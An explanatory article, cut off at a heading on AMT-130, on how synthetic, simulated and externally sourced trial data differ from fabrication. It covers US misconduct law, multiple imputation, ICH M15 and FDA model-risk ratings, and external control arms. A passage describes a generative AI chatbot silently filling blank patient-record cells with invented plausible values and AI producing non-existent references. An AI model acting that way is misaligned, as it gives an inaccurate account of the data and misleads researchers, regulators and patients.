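# Drawing the line between legitimate synthetic medical data and fabrication

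## Synthetic data, simulated patients and fabrication: what the words mean

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a plan that the researchers write in advance. Most trials compare a group that gets the treatment with a group that does not, called the control arm. The control arm's results show what would have happened without the treatment. A randomised trial assigns patients to the groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Recruiting a control arm takes time and money, and few patients with a rare or fatal disease may be willing to risk being assigned to it.

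A trial's analysis uses patient-level records, which form a table with one row for each participant and one column for each thing measured, such as age, dose or blood pressure at six months. Readers normally assume that each row describes a real person whom somebody examined. In some studies, this is untrue of some or all of the rows. Researchers may have generated these rows with a model, openly and for good reasons, and such data can sometimes help a regulator decide about a new drug. Alternatively, somebody may have invented them, which is research misconduct.

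### Four things called "synthetic"

People apply the word "synthetic" to at least four kinds of table, so it does little to distinguish the honest cases from each other, let alone from fabrication.

Some companies compare their treated patients with real patients from outside the trial, taken from a disease registry, hospital records or an older study. Many people call this group a "synthetic control arm", but the accurate name is "external control arm", because the data are real measurements made in another place or at another time.

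In trials, a digital twin is a model's prediction of how a particular participant would fare, usually without the new treatment. The participant and the measurements taken at entry are real, and only the predicted outcome comes from the model. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, use the term more broadly for virtual models of real-world systems, possibly including human patients, on which researchers can try out an intervention.

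A simulated patient, or virtual patient, exists only in a computer model, for instance a set of equations for how blood flows or how the liver clears a drug. Researchers vary the equations' settings to create a population of such patients. A study that tests a product on them is an in silico trial.

Records can also come from a generative model, which learns the patterns in its training data and produces new records, images or text that resemble it. Kokosi and Harron (2022), in *Synthetic data in medical research*, write that the aim for medical tables is to keep the same columns and number of rows as the original, and preserve some of its averages and correlations, without including information on any real individual. One of the most valuable uses they list is letting researchers write and test their code on the artificial table while they wait for permission to see the real one.

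Published definitions of "synthetic data" disagree on what the term covers, and Susser and colleagues say that no consensus exists. They quote the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, whose definition requires only that a purpose-built model or algorithm generate the data to solve a data science task. That would include data from a physiological simulator. The University of Cambridge defines synthetic data as information that AI algorithms generate to mimic real data, which would exclude the same data if the simulator runs on equations alone. For clinical trials, the most useful definition is records that a model or algorithm generated, rather than records collected from the people or events they describe. Under this definition, simulated patients and generated records are synthetic data, but an external control arm is not. A digital twin is partly synthetic,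 because its starting point is measured and its outcome is generated.

### Fabrication and falsification in US law

The main US rule on research misconduct is part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to institutions that seek or receive biomedical research money from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the rule in September 2024. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". It defines falsification as "manipulating research materials, equipment, or processes, or changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately.

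The revision took effect on 1 January 2025, but institutions must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 text unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the new text in writing. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2026), which oversees these cases within HHS, has confirmed that the updated rule now applies to all institutions.

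The definition of fabrication alone is wide enough to cover a researcher who runs a physiological simulation and publishes the output, since that researcher has literally made up data and reported them. But to find misconduct, the institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. Openly reported simulation is accepted practice in many fields, so there it is not a significant departure.

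In ordinary use, "fabrication" means inventing data and recording or reporting them as if somebody had observed them. The regulation leaves that last condition implicit, but NIH staff made it explicit in a May 2026 notice written jointly with ORI. They warned that generating data with AI "and claiming it was obtained another way" could constitute fabrication or falsification (NIH, 2026).

Under the HHS definitions, people act intentionally when they mean to carry out the act, and knowingly when they are aware of it. They act recklessly when they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after most commenters on the point called it unnecessary. Several commenters also wanted examples to distinguish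 "careless" supervision from "reckless" supervision. HHS responded by tying recklessness to research activities and a known risk, but left "careless" undefined.

That omission matters for generative AI, because the tool can invent data without anyone asking it to. Suppose a data manager asks a chatbot to tidy a table of patient records, and it fills the blank cells with plausible values. The manager passes the table to the statistician unchecked. The manager did not intend to invent data and may not know that it happened. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* raises the prospect that unintentional fabrication will become more common as researchers adopt these tools. Under the HHS rule, the manager has committed misconduct only if the lapse was reckless, which depends on whether fabrication was a "known risk".

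The definition does not specify who must know of the risk. If the manager personally had to be aware of it, ignorance is a defence. If common knowledge in the profession is enough, hardly anyone can plead ignorance now. In *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, Resnik and Hosseini (2024) pointed out that ChatGPT already carried a warning about mistakes under the text box. They argued that a person who has ChatGPT write a paper and does not check the output carefully could be liable for reckless misconduct. They wrote a few months before HHS published the current definition, but their argument fits it well, and it applies to the data manager at least as well as to someone writing a paper.

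The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to the summary in the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, undisclosed use of AI to generate or process research data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification. If the tool altered the data, the researcher has to prove that this was honest error. Disclosure helps but does not fully protect the researcher, since a disclosed use can still depart from what the field accepts. ORI also directs institutions to seek evidence beyond the output of AI detectors.

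The guidance is milder than the May notice about invented references. In the notice, NIH said that presenting non-existent, AI-generated references as real could be data fabrication. According to the University of Arizona, ORI now holds that an invented reference may fall outside the definition, unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review.

A drug company that pays for its own trial might not use any Public Health Service money, and ORI does not oversee the regulatory integrity work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and devices in the United States. The FDA can impose its own sanction by disqualifying a clinical investigator, the person responsible for running a trial at a site. The agency's page on these proceedings, *Clinical Investigators*, lists "repeatedly or deliberately" submitting false information to the sponsor or the agency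 as one of the grounds for disqualification.

The FDA explained both adverbs in the Federal Register (2012), the US government's official journal. "Repeatedly" means more than once, and two violations within a single study are enough. "Deliberately" covers both wilful falsehood and reckless disregard for whether the data are true. The agency quoted a 2008 decision in which its Commissioner defended this objective standard by saying that disqualification exists to prevent risk to patients and data, not to punish. Since either adverb is sufficient, an investigator who submits false data twice could apparently lose eligibility without any proof about state of mind, whereas the HHS rule would require proof of at least recklessness.

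A disqualified investigator may not conduct any study that supports an application for any FDA-regulated product. The FDA also tries to identify every application that contains the investigator's data, and can withdraw a product's approval if the remaining data do not justify approving it.

### Multiple imputation: an accepted use of numbers nobody observed

None of these rules forbids using numbers that nobody observed, and trial statisticians have used them for decades. When patients move away, fall ill or lose interest, their later measurements are missing. The University of Cambridge lists filling these gaps as one use of synthetic data. The established method is multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s.

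In a trial where 100 patients receive a new blood-pressure drug, 12 might miss the six-month visit. The statistician fits a model to the other 88 that predicts the six-month reading from age and the readings at entry and earlier visits. For each absent patient, the model gives a range of plausible values, and the statistician draws one at random to complete the table. The statistician does this, say, five times, each time also varying the model's coefficients within their margin of error. The five completed tables contain the same 88 observed readings but different values for the 12 imputed ones.

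Each table gets its own analysis. Suppose the average fall in blood pressure comes out at 9.7, 10.3, 10.1, 9.5 and 10.4 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). The final estimate is the mean of the five, 10.0. Its variance follows from a formula that is part of what statisticians call Rubin's rules:

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Here *m* is the number of tables, *W* is the average sampling variance within a table, and *B* is the variance of the estimates between tables. If individual patients' falls have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, *W* is 12²/100, or 1.44. The five estimates above give a *B* of 0.15. The total variance is therefore 1.62, and the standard error is the square root of that, 1.27 mmHg.

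An analyst who filled the gaps once and treated the result as 100 real measurements would report a standard error of 1.20, which is too small. Leaving out the 12 absent patients would give about 1.28. The imputed values therefore add almost no precision in this example, nor should they, because nobody measured those patients at six months. But if the absent patients were older or sicker at entry than the rest, leaving them out would bias the average, and imputation can correct for that.

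Statisticians accept the 12 imputed readings because the trial report identifies them and describes the model that produced them, so a sceptic can rerun the model or substitute another, and because the term *B* carries the added uncertainty into the result. A site coordinator who types a plausible 139 into the form of a patient who never came is fabricating data, even though the imputation model might have drawn the same number.

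Multiple imputation can still be wrong. The standard form assumes that absent patients resemble attending patients with the same recorded history. If people stayed away because the drug made them feel ill, and the table doesn't record that, the imputed readings will be inaccurate and the formula will not reveal the error. Careful researchers therefore repeat the analysis under less favourable assumptions, for instance by adding 5 mmHg to every imputed reading, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

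### One comparison table, five possible origins

Suppose this blood-pressure trial had no control arm. The company submits data on its 100 treated patients and a comparison table of 100 rows, each describing a patient who did not take the drug. Row 37 describes a 61-year-old woman whose blood pressure was 152 at entry and 149 at six months. The table could have been produced in any of five ways.

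| Origin of the table | How the 149 got into row 37 |
|---|---|
| A registry | A nurse measured it in a real woman who was never in the trial |
| A prediction model | The model estimated what treated patient 37, a real woman of 61, would have reached without the drug |
| A physiological simulation | Equations for the heart and blood vessels produced it for a woman who exists only in the computer |
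| A generative model | The model learned from thousands of real records and wrote the entire row |
| Someone's invention | An employee typed a number that looked about right |

If the five tables also match in every cell, the same statistical test will give the same result for the drug whichever one the company sends. Yet hardly anyone would want a regulator to treat the five alike. How much proof the regulator should ask for also depends on the question the table is used to answer.

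Neither accuracy nor the use of a model fully explains the difference between them. A registry of real people can mislead badly if its patients were sicker than those in the trial, and someone who invents data can guess well. Legitimate methods such as multiple imputation use models. The same table can also move between categories. A company could generate it with AI and submit it as registry data, and the 149 in row 37 would not change.

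## How regulators decide how much proof a model needs

Suppose the 149 in row 37 came from a prediction model, and the company openly reports this. The regulator then has to decide how much testing to demand before relying on the number. American and European regulators now share a method for this, set out in guideline M15 on "model-informed drug development". The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry experts write common technical guidelines, adopted M15 in January 2026. The FDA published the US version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect in the European Union on 23 July.

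M15 covers computer models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug. These include models of how the body handles a drug, models of how a disease progresses, and AI and machine learning. M15 is advisory in the United States, so a company may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

Several of M15's ideas come from mechanical engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for the verification and validation of computer models of medical devices. ASME wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the forces on an artificial hip. The standard's main contribution was to make engineers judge a model for one stated job. They write down the question, the model's role in answering it and the risk of relying on the model before deciding how hard to test it. A hip simulation might need little testing if it helps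 engineers choose between two prototypes, but a great deal if it replaces a laboratory test of the finished implant. The FDA's 2023 guidance on device simulation follows the same approach.

### From the question to the model's risk

Under M15, a company fills in an assessment table for each question it wants a model to help answer. The table starts with six main entries, two of which are descriptions. The other four are ratings of low, medium or high, each with a written justification.

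The first step is to define the question of interest, which concerns the drug and can be broader than the model's task. For example, the question might be whether a drug lowers blood pressure. To help answer it, the model might calculate what patient 37's reading would have been.

The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering that question. In this entry, the company describes the model, the data that went into it and any other evidence that bears on the answer. The company must therefore identify which numbers a model produced. An employee who typed in the comparison table by hand could not complete the entry honestly.

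Model influence is how much weight the model's results will carry in the decision relative to the other evidence. If they are the only evidence, ICH expects model influence to be rated high.

The consequence of a wrong decision is the harm it could cause, for example if patients take an unsafe or useless drug. Its rating combines how severe the harm would be with how likely the mistake is to cause it.

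Model risk combines influence and consequence. The risk is low when both are low and high when both are high. When they differ, the rating "may be driven by the most influential of the two items", according to the FDA, and the company has to explain its choice. Each rating applies to one use of the model, so the same software can be low-risk in one part of an application and high-risk in another.

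Despite its name, model impact measures how far the company's plan departs from the evidence regulators normally expect for that question. It is not a factor in model risk. A high rating mainly means that the company and the regulator need to talk early.

### Verification, validation and applicability

The model risk rating then determines how thoroughly the company must test the model. ICH divides the testing into verification, validation and an assessment of applicability.

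Verification means checking that the code, equations and calculations are correct. If a program reads a blank cell as a blood pressure of zero, verification should catch it.

Validation compares the model with data and existing knowledge. ICH uses the word broadly to include evaluating the model's structure and assumptions. External validation is a stricter check that uses independent data. ICH encourages it in general and considers it essential for some uses, depending partly on the model risk. It is particularly valuable for AI because of overfitting, a problem M15 mentions. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training records, so it predicts outcomes well for those patients but badly for new ones.

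Applicability concerns whether the data and the model are adequate for each intended use. A model validated as accurate at predicting blood pressure in elderly hospital patients might still be of little use to a company studying healthy 40-year-olds with mildly raised readings.

ICH recommends that companies write down the planned tests and the criteria for passing them before they open the data or run the analysis. They should report and explain any later change. They should also make the data and code behind the evidence available to the regulator so that its reviewers can check the work.

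### One blood-pressure model, used twice

For example, the company might train an AI model on the records of several thousand patients. The model would use a person's age, medical history and current blood pressure to predict their blood pressure six months later without the new drug. It would also estimate how much the change would vary between patients.

The company first uses the model to plan a randomised trial with a control arm. A standard formula gives the number of patients, *n*, that each group needs:

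$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 1.28)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the smallest benefit the trial should be able to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of patients' changes in blood pressure. The figures 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of size *δ*. If *σ* is 12 mmHg, as the model estimates, the trial needs about 121 patients per group to detect a benefit of 5 mmHg.

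If *σ* is really 14, the trial will have only about a 79% chance of detecting that benefit, which could waste money and the participants' time. But misjudging *σ* would not make a useless drug look effective, because the final analysis compares treated people with untreated people and uses the variation observed in the trial.

Now suppose the company skips the control arm and gives the drug to 100 patients. Their blood pressure falls by 10 mmHg on average. The model predicts that it would have fallen by 3 mmHg without the drug, so the company claims a benefit of 7 mmHg. However, people in trials may take their existing tablets more reliably because a nurse counts the leftovers. If that alone would have lowered their blood pressure by 8 mmHg, the drug's true benefit is only 2 mmHg. The standard error, about 1.2 mmHg, doesn't account for this 5 mmHg mistake, and enrolling 1,000 patients would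 reduce the standard error without correcting the mistake.

The company might rate the two uses as follows.

| Element | Choosing the sample size | Only evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | How many patients does the trial need? | Does the drug lower blood pressure? |
| Context of use | Estimates the variation between patients; earlier trials also provide estimates | Predicts each treated patient's reading without the drug; no control arm |
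| Model influence | Low: the earlier trials carry most of the weight | High: there is no other evidence |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: the trial is too small or too large | High: patients rely on a drug that barely works and some have strokes |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Model impact | Low: planners routinely use past data this way | High: regulators would normally expect a control arm |

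Modest testing should be enough for the sample size. The company checks its code, compares the model's 12 mmHg with figures from earlier trials, and repeats the calculation with less favourable values. At 14 mmHg, it would need about 165 patients per group, and it may recruit that many to be safe.

The claim of benefit needs much more proof. The company should test the model on untreated patients from trials that were not used to build it, preferably trials with similar visits and tablet counts. It should also state beforehand how large an average error it will accept. Since the claimed benefit is 7 mmHg, it might propose a limit of 1 mmHg. If individual prediction errors have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, estimating the average error to within 1 mmHg would take about 550 untreated patients. The company would also have to show that those patients resemble the 100 in its own trial. Even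 then, the regulator might reasonably ask why the company did not recruit a control arm instead.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA had already proposed a similar method specifically for AI. In January 2025 it published a draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA credits V&V 40 for the main concepts in the first three of its seven steps:

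1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility, meaning trust in its output, backed by evidence, for that context of use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The agency illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in past trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. An error could leave someone without proper treatment during a reaction, so the consequence is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

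Drug B is an injection that comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check how full each vial is. A badly filled vial could lead to a dosing error, so the consequence of a wrong decision is high. But staff also measure a sample from each batch by another method, which lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. The maker of Drug B therefore can't argue that a badly filled vial matters less because the camera is good. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, as it does with the batch samples.

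In step 4, the company describes the model, its training data and how it will test the model. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from a different trial or health system. Each performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a doctor makes the final decision with the model's help, the company should test the doctor and the model together. The FDA may request minimal detail about a low-risk model, but expects stricter pass criteria and fuller documentation for a high-risk one.

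A model that falls short at step 7 may still be usable. The company can bring in other evidence to rely less on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more training data, add safeguards, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it must revise or abandon the proposed use. The maker of the blood-pressure drug could reduce the model's influence by recruiting even a small control arm.

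The draft excludes AI for drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as a tool that helps write an application, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The chatbot that fills a data manager's blank cells with plausible values would not be exempt, because those values affect the results.

The FDA's draft has no specific rules for synthetic data. A control group created by a generative model would still seem to fall within its scope, since an AI would be producing data to support a decision about effectiveness. The FDA also wants development and test data to be "accurate, complete, and traceable". This is a problem for generated records used to train or test another model, because they can be traced only to the model that generated them, not to a patient.

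Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed the guidance as "still pending finalization" in July 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The guidance will still be non-binding once it is final.

### Principles and official statements in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles of good practice for AI that generates evidence at any phase of a drug's life (FDA, 2026). Several repeat, in general terms, the method above of defining the context of use, matching the effort to the risk, documenting the data and checking the model over time. Others call for human-centred design and adherence to standards. Ropes &amp; Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026), a law firm's summary, also mentions performance tests of "complete systems", which would presumably include the people who act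 on a model's output.

The principles contain no rating scale. Another law firm, McGuireWoods, notes that they are not formal guidance for industry but expects them to shape the guidance both agencies write next.

The FDA's drug centre counted more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In May 2026 Mark Abdoo, the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, put the total for the drug and biologics centres at more than 1,000. In *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*, Abdoo (2026) told other regulators that they should be able to understand what question a model addresses, what data went into it, how its developers assessed bias and performance, how the company will monitor it, and when human judgement remains essential.

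A month later, Anindita Saha of the FDA's device centre told a conference that the agency was working to finalise the 2025 draft, which had received over 1,400 comments (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). In July the drug centre added to its plans another document on checking the software of AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical studies (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

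Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) has called AI "super intelligence" in its documents since November 2026. All the guidance described above is older and uses "AI", which is still the usual term elsewhere.

### Ratings without a pass mark

The main weakness of this method is that the company rates its own model first. A low rating means less testing, so the company has an interest in giving one. Under M15, the company's own team also decides whether the model's results count as evidence, before the regulator reviews them.

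A company and a regulator can reasonably disagree about the ratings, and M15 has no rule for settling the disagreement. In the blood-pressure example, the company might rate the consequence of a wrong decision as medium, arguing that doctors measure blood pressure regularly and would switch any patient whose reading did not fall to another drug. The regulator could reply that one person's readings vary between visits by more than the drug's claimed effect, so a doctor might not notice for years that the drug wasn't working.

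Neither document states how accurate a model must be, so a company can follow every step and still not know whether an average error of 2 mmHg will pass. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that speakers at a food and drug law conference in December 2025 asked the FDA for more clarity about AI that companies use to develop or manufacture a product.

Regulators want companies to settle the risk rating and the testing plan with them in advance. The FDA expects to comment on both, and says that rating a model takes judgement from the agency as well as the company. If the agency thinks the rating is too low, it can say so before the company spends money on tests. At step 7, the FDA can also find the model's credibility insufficient even if the company is satisfied. ICH deliberately kept the part of M15 on testing general so that it would suit many kinds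 of model.

A single pass mark would not suit every use of a model. An average error of 2 mmHg hardly matters when a company is choosing a sample size, but it would undermine a claimed benefit of 3 mmHg. M15 therefore calls for criteria specific to each question, which can include numerical thresholds. The company has to propose and defend these criteria.

It does less to address the concern about consistency. Two review teams could accept different limits for similar drugs, and neither document has a mechanism to prevent this. Worked examples would help, and ICH promised training materials with a completed assessment table, but these were still in development when the FDA issued M15 in June.

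Early discussion also depends on experienced staff at the agency. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Commissioner Marty Makary, a strong supporter of AI, and the FDA's chief AI officer had both left by July 2026. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, formerly the drug centre's contact for the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

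## Control groups built from patients outside the trial

Doctors and nurses measured every patient in an external control arm, so the company does not have to defend a model's predictions, but it must show that those patients are a fair comparison for the people in the trial. People who join trials tend to live near a large hospital and be well enough to travel there. Patients in a registry may be older, or may have been ill for longer before a doctor recognised the disease. Without randomisation, the company has to find these differences and correct for them one at a time.

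Statisticians call the condition that the company needs exchangeability. Two groups are exchangeable if they would have had the same average outcome without the drug. Nobody can observe how the treated patients would have fared untreated, so nobody can confirm this from the data. Companies therefore rely on a more modest assumption, that treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics would have fared alike:

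$$Y^0 \perp A \mid X$$

Here *Y*⁰ is a patient's outcome without the drug, *A* is the patient's group, and *X* is everything relevant on record, such as age and severity. The formula means that among patients with the same *X*, knowing the group doesn't help predict *Y*⁰.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), a draft guidance document, is the main American text on external controls. The agency has recognised externally controlled trials for decades. They are most convincing when the disease follows a known course and does not improve by itself, and when the drug has a large effect. For example, tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so cancer researchers often measure shrinkage in trials with no control arm. But the FDA warns that in many situations, however rare the disease, an externally controlled trial is unlikely to provide credible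 evidence of benefit.

### Choosing the patients and starting the clock

A company first has to decide where its controls will come from. One advantage of using patients from an earlier trial is that staff examined them on a schedule and by written rules. But their results may already be public, which lets a company pick a trial whose control patients did unusually badly. The FDA therefore asks companies to list every data source they looked at, justify the ones they used or rejected, and keep an audit trail of who opened the data and which analyses they ran.

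The company then applies the trial's entry criteria to the source, but the source may lack the necessary information. A registry, for example, may not record smoking or how well patients could care for themselves. The meaning of a diagnosis can also change. Doctors once recognised some genetic disorders by their symptoms, and now find them earlier with a genetic test. Patients from the older period would have died sooner after diagnosis than patients in a new trial, even if the new drug did nothing.

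Both groups also need the same starting point for follow-up, which the FDA calls the index date or time zero. A mistake here can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial enrols people whose cancer has stopped responding to standard treatment, and the new drug takes two months to arrange. Of every 100 such people, 10 die during those two months and another 40 die later in the first year, with or without the drug. If the company starts follow-up when standard treatment fails, 50 of 100 external controls die within the year. But the treated group contains only people who lived long enough to get the drug, so 40 of 90 die, or 44%. Epidemiologists call the two months "immortal time", because nobody in the treated group could have died during it.

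In this case, if the disease has an event that immediately leads to treatment, such as a stroke or heart attack, the company could count time from that event for both groups. Gradually worsening heart failure has no such event. Choosing a start date is even harder for controls who received no treatment, because they have no first dose to count from.

Finally, the outcome has to mean the same thing in both groups. Cancer trials scan patients at fixed intervals and measure tumours by a standard method. Ordinary clinics scan when a doctor sees a reason to, so they may find the same growth months later. Hospital records are more reliable for strokes than for when a child first walks. Where possible, the FDA wants reviewers to assess outcomes without knowing which patients received the drug.

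### Propensity weighting

Even after all this, the two groups usually differ. Suppose a company gives a new drug to 100 people with a chronic skin disease, 60 of whom have severe disease. It finds 100 external controls who used only ordinary creams, 30 of whom have severe disease. Among the controls, 20% of severe cases and 50% of mild cases respond, meaning their skin largely clears. That makes 6 responses among the 30 severe controls and 35 among the 70 mild ones, or 41% overall. In the treated group, 40% respond. The drug looks useless on these figures, but the treated group had twice as many severe cases, which are harder to treat.

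The usual correction uses the propensity score, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983. Here it is the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the treated group rather than the control group. The company pools both groups and estimates the score, normally with a regression on many characteristics. If severity is the only characteristic, division is enough. The pool contains 90 severe patients, 60 of them treated, so their score is 60/90, or 0.67. It also contains 110 mild patients, 40 of them treated, so their score is 40/110, or 0.36.

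Some companies use the score for matching, which means finding one or more controls with a similar score for each treated patient. Others keep all the controls and weight them. To make the controls resemble the treated group, each treated patient gets a weight of 1 and each control gets

$$w = \frac{e(X)}{1 - e(X)}$$

where *e*(*X*) is the propensity score. A severe control gets a weight of 2 and a mild control a weight of 0.57. The 30 severe controls now count as 60 people and the 70 mild ones as 40, which is the mix in the treated group. The weighted response rate is

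$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 32\%$$

The drug now appears to have raised the response rate by 8 percentage points, from 32% to 40%.

The correction costs precision, because a few people now do much of the work. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{142.9} = 70$$

The 100 weighted controls carry about as much information as 70 unweighted ones. If only one of the 100 had been severe, that person would have received a weight of 60, and the effective number of controls would have dropped below 3. If none had been severe, weighting could not have fixed the comparison. Using a generative model to create extra severe patients would add rows to the table, but no patients whose skin a doctor had examined.

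With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point benefit runs from about −6 to 22 points, so chance alone could explain it. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same proportions, the interval would be 4 to 12 points, but an unrecorded difference between the groups could still explain the benefit.

### How large a hidden difference would erase the result

Suppose patients who have a relative to help them apply their ordinary cream respond more often, with or without the new drug. These patients may also find it easier to join a trial. If the registry doesn't record whether patients have help at home, weighting can't correct for it.

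A tipping-point analysis calculates how bad this would have to be to change the conclusion. The false benefit equals the effect of help on the response rate multiplied by the difference between the groups in how many people have it. These combinations would each produce the full 8 points with a drug that did nothing:

| How much help at home raises the response rate | Extra share of treated patients who have help |
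|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 points |
| 20 points | 40 points |
| 30 points | 27 points |
| 40 points | 20 points |

The top row is hard to believe, since it would require about 90% of treated patients and 10% of controls to have help. The third row is easier to believe. Severity, the characteristic the company did record, changed the response rate by 30 points and differed between the groups by 30 points, so a second characteristic almost as important would erase the result. Dermatologists would have to judge whether one exists, but they know what size of effect to look for.

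The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, puts the same idea into a single number. It uses the ratio of the two response rates, *RR*, which here is 40/32, or 1.25:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)} = 1.25 + \sqrt{1.25 \times 0.25} = 1.81$$

A hidden characteristic could explain away the benefit if it made a response 1.81 times as likely and was 1.81 times as common in the treated group. If one ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Severity exceeds both, because mild patients responded 2.5 times as often as severe ones and severe disease was twice as common among the treated. An E-value of 1.81 therefore offers little protection, and it applies only to the best estimate. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no benefit even without a hidden difference.

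The FDA asks companies to plan such analyses in advance but does not prescribe a method. It also cautions against responding to doubts with increasingly complex statistics, because each addition usually brings assumptions that nobody can check.

### What regulators ask for

In the 2023 draft, the FDA asks the company to settle the whole design, including the choice of control arm, before the trial starts, and to send the agency the protocol and statistical plan before enrolling anyone. The people who make these decisions should not have seen the controls' outcomes, although they may check practical matters such as how many values are missing. A company should therefore not run a trial without a control arm and choose a comparison group after seeing the results.

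Existing regulations require a marketing application to contain the data on each patient in both arms, so a company that rents access to a hospital database needs a contract that lets it submit those data. The FDA also expects its inspectors to have access to the original records. In the blood-pressure example, an inspector could ask for the clinic note where a nurse recorded row 37's reading of 149. Such a request would be a serious obstacle for an employee who had made up the reading, and for a supplier like Surgisphere. Independent reviewers could not obtain Surgisphere's hospital data, and journals then retracted the resulting papers in 2020.

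The FDA issued the draft for comment in February 2023 and had not finalised it by 2024. The draft does not cover a common hybrid design, in which a randomised trial adds outside patients to its own small control arm.

In June 2026 the FDA revised a broader draft on what counts as "substantial evidence" that a drug works, the legal standard for approval. Companies have traditionally expected to need two good trials. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new draft centres on one persuasive trial plus confirmatory evidence. Registry data on untreated patients can be part of that confirmatory evidence if the disease's normal course is well known and bias or chance could hardly explain the trial's result. Outside patients could therefore also be used to support a randomised trial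 that already shows a benefit, where a flaw in the comparison does less damage than if they are the only control group.

In its 2024 reflection paper on single-arm trials, in which everyone gets the drug, the EMA asks whether the outcome could have occurred without treatment. If almost no patient's tumour would have shrunk untreated, each shrinkage is evidence for the drug. A patient's survival time isn't evidence in the same way, because some untreated patients live for years. In May 2026 the agency followed with a concept paper setting out what new guidance should cover. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) consulted in 2025 on a draft guideline for external control arms built from routine health data. Like the other two, it prefers a randomised trial where one is feasible and wants companies to discuss alternatives early.

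### Eflornithine: controls from an earlier cancer trial

In December 2023 the FDA approved eflornithine for high-risk neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells that mostly affects young children. Many patients go into remission after intensive treatment and then relapse. The manufacturer, US WorldMeds, wanted to show that the tablets made relapse less likely, but had no randomised trial.

The main evidence came from 105 patients who took eflornithine after their earlier treatment had worked. The controls came from a Children's Oncology Group trial in which 1,241 patients had received immunotherapy but not eflornithine. The analysis matched 90 treated patients to 270 controls by propensity score. Relapse, a new cancer or death occurred at about half the rate in the treated group (hazard ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.85). For death alone, the hazard ratio was 0.32 (0.15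 to 0.70).

Because the trial was not randomised, the comparison was repeated in other subgroups and with other statistical methods. The hazard ratio for relapse or death stayed between 0.43 and 0.59, although the confidence interval around 0.59 extended to 1.27 and so included 1, which would mean no benefit. In October 2023, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 6 that the evidence was sufficient.

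This comparison was easier to accept than most external comparisons for several reasons. Both groups had been in trials, so staff had followed them closely. Death is not open to interpretation, and a patient's hopes are unlikely to affect whether a tumour returns. The effect was also large. Six advisers were still unconvinced, which is reasonable because the whole case depended on 90 treated patients and on the matching having accounted for the important differences between the groups.

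### AMT-130: the FDA changes its position

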